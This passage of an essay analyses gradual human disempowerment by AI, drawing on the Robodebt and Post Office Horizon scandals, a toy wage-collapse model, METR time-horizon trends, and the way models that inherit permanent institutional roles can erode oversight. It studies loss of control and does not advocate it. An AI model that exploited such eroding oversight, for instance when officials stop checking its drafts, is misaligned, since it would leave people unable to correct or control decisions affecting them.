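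In 2019 the government consented to court orders in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. It accepted that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish a debt, BTW Media reports, and soon afterwards it stopped raising debts this way. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging, and the prime minister apologised, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later uncovered evidence that led to a further settlement of A$475 million, bringing the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*).

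Robodebt is a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system must prove itself in minor work before anyone trusts it with serious decisions. The inquiry's commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A short trial with casual workers would have exposed the fault. But the department had little reason to look for it, because false debts brought in money and its mistakes hurt the recipients rather than the department. Most of the predictive tools that Narayanan and Kapoor list use old statistical methods, which also suggests that software needs very little sophistication to gain authority over people's lives.

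### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches around September 1999. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew it could show losses that had not happened. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, started complaining almost immediately. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system made such errors. The Post Office still insisted that Horizon's data were accurate and made postmasters repay the apparent losses. From 2000 to 2013 it also prosecuted people in England and Wales using those data. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and some 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

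A postmaster accused of theft had to dispute the only record of the alleged loss. The errors were intermittent, other people ran the software, and the Post Office maintained that only dishonesty could explain the losses. Postmasters formed a campaign group in 2009. By 2016 about 555 of them were ready to sue together, and in 2019, twenty years after the software was first installed, a judge accepted their main arguments. Compensation took longer still, and about 10,000 people were eligible for it by mid-2025. Police hope to send prosecutors their files on possible crimes by early 2028, but say that without more staff this could be delayed by up to five years (Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*).

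Robodebt ended much sooner, after a little over four years, probably in part because anyone with payslips could show that the averaging was wrong. A postmaster would have had to catch an intermittent fault inside a large computer system. A modern AI model would usually be closer to Horizon, because its users may be unable to trace why it gave an answer, and it may give a different one next time.

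Ministers and managers, not simple software, controlled these institutions. Ministers could have stopped Robodebt whenever they wanted, and the Post Office's managers could have believed the postmasters. The people subject to their decisions lost effective control to other people who hid behind a computer's figures. With more honest managers, the same programs would have done far less harm. So the low level of capability was sufficient only when combined with an institution that refused to listen.

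The loss was also neither permanent nor society-wide. Recovery came largely from outside the institutions, through courts, members of Parliament and, in Britain, a television drama that made the public angry. None of them needed Horizon or Robodebt to do their own work. But British criminal courts were not fully separate from Horizon, because they had convicted people for years on the basis of its faulty data.

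Every Post Office branch still uses a version of Horizon. The judgments changed what the Post Office could claim about the system and gave postmasters a way to challenge it, but the Post Office still depends on it. Correcting a harmful use of software can therefore be much easier than going back to working without it.

### Onset and completion

Slow failure begins when people start losing effective control of institutions faster than they restore it. It is complete when they no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. Its onset and completion may require very different AI capabilities.

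By this definition, a single case like Robodebt would not mark the onset of slow failure, because Australians got the debts cancelled, but many such cases could. Suppose ten institutions a year lose effective control of some important decision. If each takes four years to regain it, as with Robodebt, about 40 will lack control at any time. If each takes twenty years, as with Horizon, the number will settle at about 200. The number will grow further if losses become more frequent or recoveries take longer.

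More capable AI could lengthen recoveries by giving people fewer reasons to complain. Robodebt angered hundreds of thousands of people. Software that calculated benefits correctly would anger very few, even if nobody in the department was still able to question the policy behind it. A society might therefore keep software that slowly weakens its control because it works well, even after repeatedly throwing out software that doesn't. For losses to accumulate, AI probably has to be good enough that institutions want to keep it. Robodebt didn't meet that standard, but AI could meet it long before it does every job better than a person.

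Kulveit and colleagues attribute disempowerment to machines that are more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", yet they say it could happen without any single transformative advance. These claims are consistent if we separate the onset of disempowerment from its completion, because AI can reach the level needed for completion gradually. If AI learned to do another 2% of the economy's work each year, it would reach 90% after 45 years without a dramatic breakthrough. People could start losing influence early in that period and still have enough for decades to recover what they had lost.

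Complete disempowerment needs the higher capability level because people keep some leverage as long as others need their work. If AI ran an electricity company but people still had to repair the lines, the repair crews could cut off power to everything else, including the AI. They would keep some of that leverage until machines could climb poles in a storm and somebody had built enough of them.

In a 2024 estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that people would go extinct by gradually ceding control to artificial general intelligence *after* its development. He thought most of this would happen between 2030 and 2040. These are one person's guesses, but they describe a way that a slow failure could begin when AI systems were already more capable than people.

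### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Pay is one sign of how much others need people's work, but it can be misleading. In the simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. A much simpler economy, with invented figures, shows how pay can rise as machines replace workers, then collapse while some work still requires people.

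Imagine that every product takes one day's work, split into many equal steps. The economy has 100 workers, plus machines that can do the work of 900 more, but only on steps that AI has mastered. Running the machines costs nothing, any worker can do any step, and employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output.

| Steps that only people can do | Products made per day | Extra products from one more worker |
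|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 20% | 500 | 5 |
| 12% | 833 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 |

At first there are too few people to keep the machines busy. When machines can do only half of the steps and people must do the rest, each worker can contribute to two products a day, and most of the machines stand idle. An employer who finds another worker can make two more products a day, so employers bid wages up. The fewer steps people have to do, the more products each person can help to make.

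The shortage ends when people are needed for only 10% of the steps. At that point, 100 workers and all the machines are busy, making 1,000 products a day. If AI can then do more of the steps, there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, and the surplus workers have to do steps that machines can also do, where each extra worker adds only one product a day. Because workers can replace one another, pay for the human-only steps falls too. Wages drop from nearly ten times their starting level back to that level, even though output is at its peak and people are still needed for some steps.

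The point of collapse depends on the number of machines as well as on what they can do. With *N* workers and machines equivalent to *K* workers, it comes when the share of steps that only people can do falls to:

*N* / (*N* + *K*)

Wages would collapse when AI learns new tasks faster than companies build the machines to do them, so the collapse could happen at different capability levels. If the economy had machines for only 100 workers' worth of labour, wages would double, then collapse while half of the steps still needed people. If it had machines for 1,900 workers' worth, wages would keep rising until only 5% of the steps needed people.

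Real workers are not interchangeable, so a shortage of surgeons could keep surgeons' pay high long after clerks' pay had fallen. The model also assumes that the list of steps never changes, but Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect it to keep changing. They argue that when a task becomes automatic, its price tends to fall and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. If people found new work as quickly as AI learned the old tasks, the share of human-only steps would never reach the point of collapse. How long this could continue depends on AI's capability, since a sufficiently general system might learn the new tasks as soon as people invented them.

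If the model is roughly right, people's leverage could be greatest shortly before they lose it. When people do only 12% of the steps, a general strike would still stop all production. But workers earning eight times their old wage would have little reason to strike, and they might take their rising pay as proof that AI didn't threaten them. By the time their pay fell and they had a reason to strike, employers would have machines for nearly everything.

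People could then live on investments instead of wages. But Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that owning capital would not be enough to keep power. He points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of the aristocrats stayed rich, however, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than poverty.

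### How much capability grows during the wait

The onset and completion levels are the lowest capabilities that would be enough for slow failure to begin and to finish. Institutions may not start to depend on AI at the onset level, though. They might wait for years after a system becomes useful, and by then developers will be selling much better systems.

METR tracks capability by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026 and by Anthropic in June, were about four months. If an institution waits for *L* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows during the wait by a factor of:

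2^(*L*/*d*)

| Adoption lag | Growth if the horizon doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 3-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | About 35-fold | About 500-fold |
| 5 years | About 380-fold | About 33,000-fold |

If a model could do an eight-hour task at the start of a five-year wait, 380-fold growth would take it to tasks that need about a year and a half of full-time work. Growth of 33,000-fold would take it to tasks lasting about 130 working years, which nobody could set or mark. A doubling time of 89 days would give growth of about 1.5 million-fold. Small differences in the doubling time therefore produce very large differences in the result. These figures are arithmetic rather than a forecast, since no trend of this kind can continue forever.

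METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't tell whether the recent pace is continuing. A correction in March 2026 also lowered some recent results by up to 20%. Completing a task half the time is far from good enough for most institutions. A hospital that can accept one error in 5,000 cases may gain very little from a model that attempts longer tasks but still makes one error in 50. The horizon also doesn't measure performance on work that can't be reduced to a task with a clear result, such as much of what a minister or a judge does.

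Other things being equal, an institution that takes longer to adopt AI will begin with a more capable system. Even if the horizon doubled only every two years, it would grow nearly sixfold during a five-year wait.

Slow adoption therefore has both advantages and drawbacks. An office that waits should get a system that makes fewer mistakes, and researchers will have had longer to study it. But the staff would not have learned where a weaker model failed or got used to correcting it. Their first system would rarely make obvious errors and could perhaps do whole jobs from the first day, so the office might hand over as much work in one year as an early adopter had in six. A long lag before adoption doesn't guarantee a gradual handover afterwards, and people may need the gradual handover more than the lag if they are to notice what is happening.

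### One approved model or a permanent role

After adoption, the effect of further AI progress depends on what the institution approved. It may approve one particular model and keep using it, as many hospitals did with Epic's first sepsis model even after a better version came out. In such cases, even large gains in frontier capability change nothing in practice until the institution decides to adopt a newer model.

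Alternatively, an institution may create a role for AI and let its supplier fill that role with each new model. For example, a ministry might subscribe to an assistant that drafts replies to the public. The supplier improves the model every few months, while the contract, the login and the staff's instructions stay the same. Programmers who use Claude Code can already get a better model without choosing a new tool.

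| Over five years after adoption | One approved model | A role that receives each new model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in time horizon, if it doubles every seven months | None | About 380-fold |
| Further decisions to adopt | One for every upgrade | None |
| Change in a survey of who uses AI | None | None |

The last row shows a problem with tracking disempowerment through adoption figures. Two ministries could both report using AI every year, even if one kept the same spelling checker while the other acquired a system that could write its regulations.

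A better model in the same role doesn't automatically gain more authority. If the ministry's assistant can only produce drafts, a new version has the same limit. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such limits, along with designs that let people reverse a system's actions. Officials are more likely to change how they treat the drafts. An official has to read every draft when one in ten contains a mistake, but reading them all feels like a waste of time when only one in a thousand does. If the official stopped reading them, the assistant would have the same permissions as before, but the official would no longer have effective control. In the earlier formula that weights institutions by influence, the share of AI decisions without effective control would rise while adoption stayed the same.

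When a new version of a system takes over a role, it can also inherit the trust placed in the old one. The Post Office replaced Horizon's original software in 2010 and again in 2017. The 2010 version sometimes produced false losses too, but the Post Office used it as evidence against postmasters, as it had the original. Even the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, assumed when he began hearing evidence that the 2017 version was much more robust. He now says this assumption may not be wholly justified. A new AI model may behave quite differently from the one the institution came to trust, because developers train it in new ways as well as making it more capable.

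The normal-technology view is stronger if each new model must be approved separately. Every improvement would then have to go through the same slow process of testing, purchase and reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that society would change gradually however quickly developers improved their methods, and people would have a chance to refuse each new model.

Permanent roles weaken that argument, because the slow process happens only once. A court system may take fifteen years to accept an AI research assistant, but after that a better model could replace it overnight. The requirement that a system prove itself in minor work would also delay the new model less, since an earlier model would have passed the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a court would still need time to reorganise around whatever the new model could do, just as factories did with electric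 motors. That would delay the largest gains in output more than it would delay the loss of control in the ministry, which only requires officials to stop reading the model's work.

An institution that has given AI a permanent role can go back to approving each model separately by testing every new model before it goes live and keeping the old one available in case the new one fails. The drawback is that the familiar model may be worse than its replacement. Hospitals that stayed with Epic's first sepsis model continued to miss cases that the newer one would have caught.
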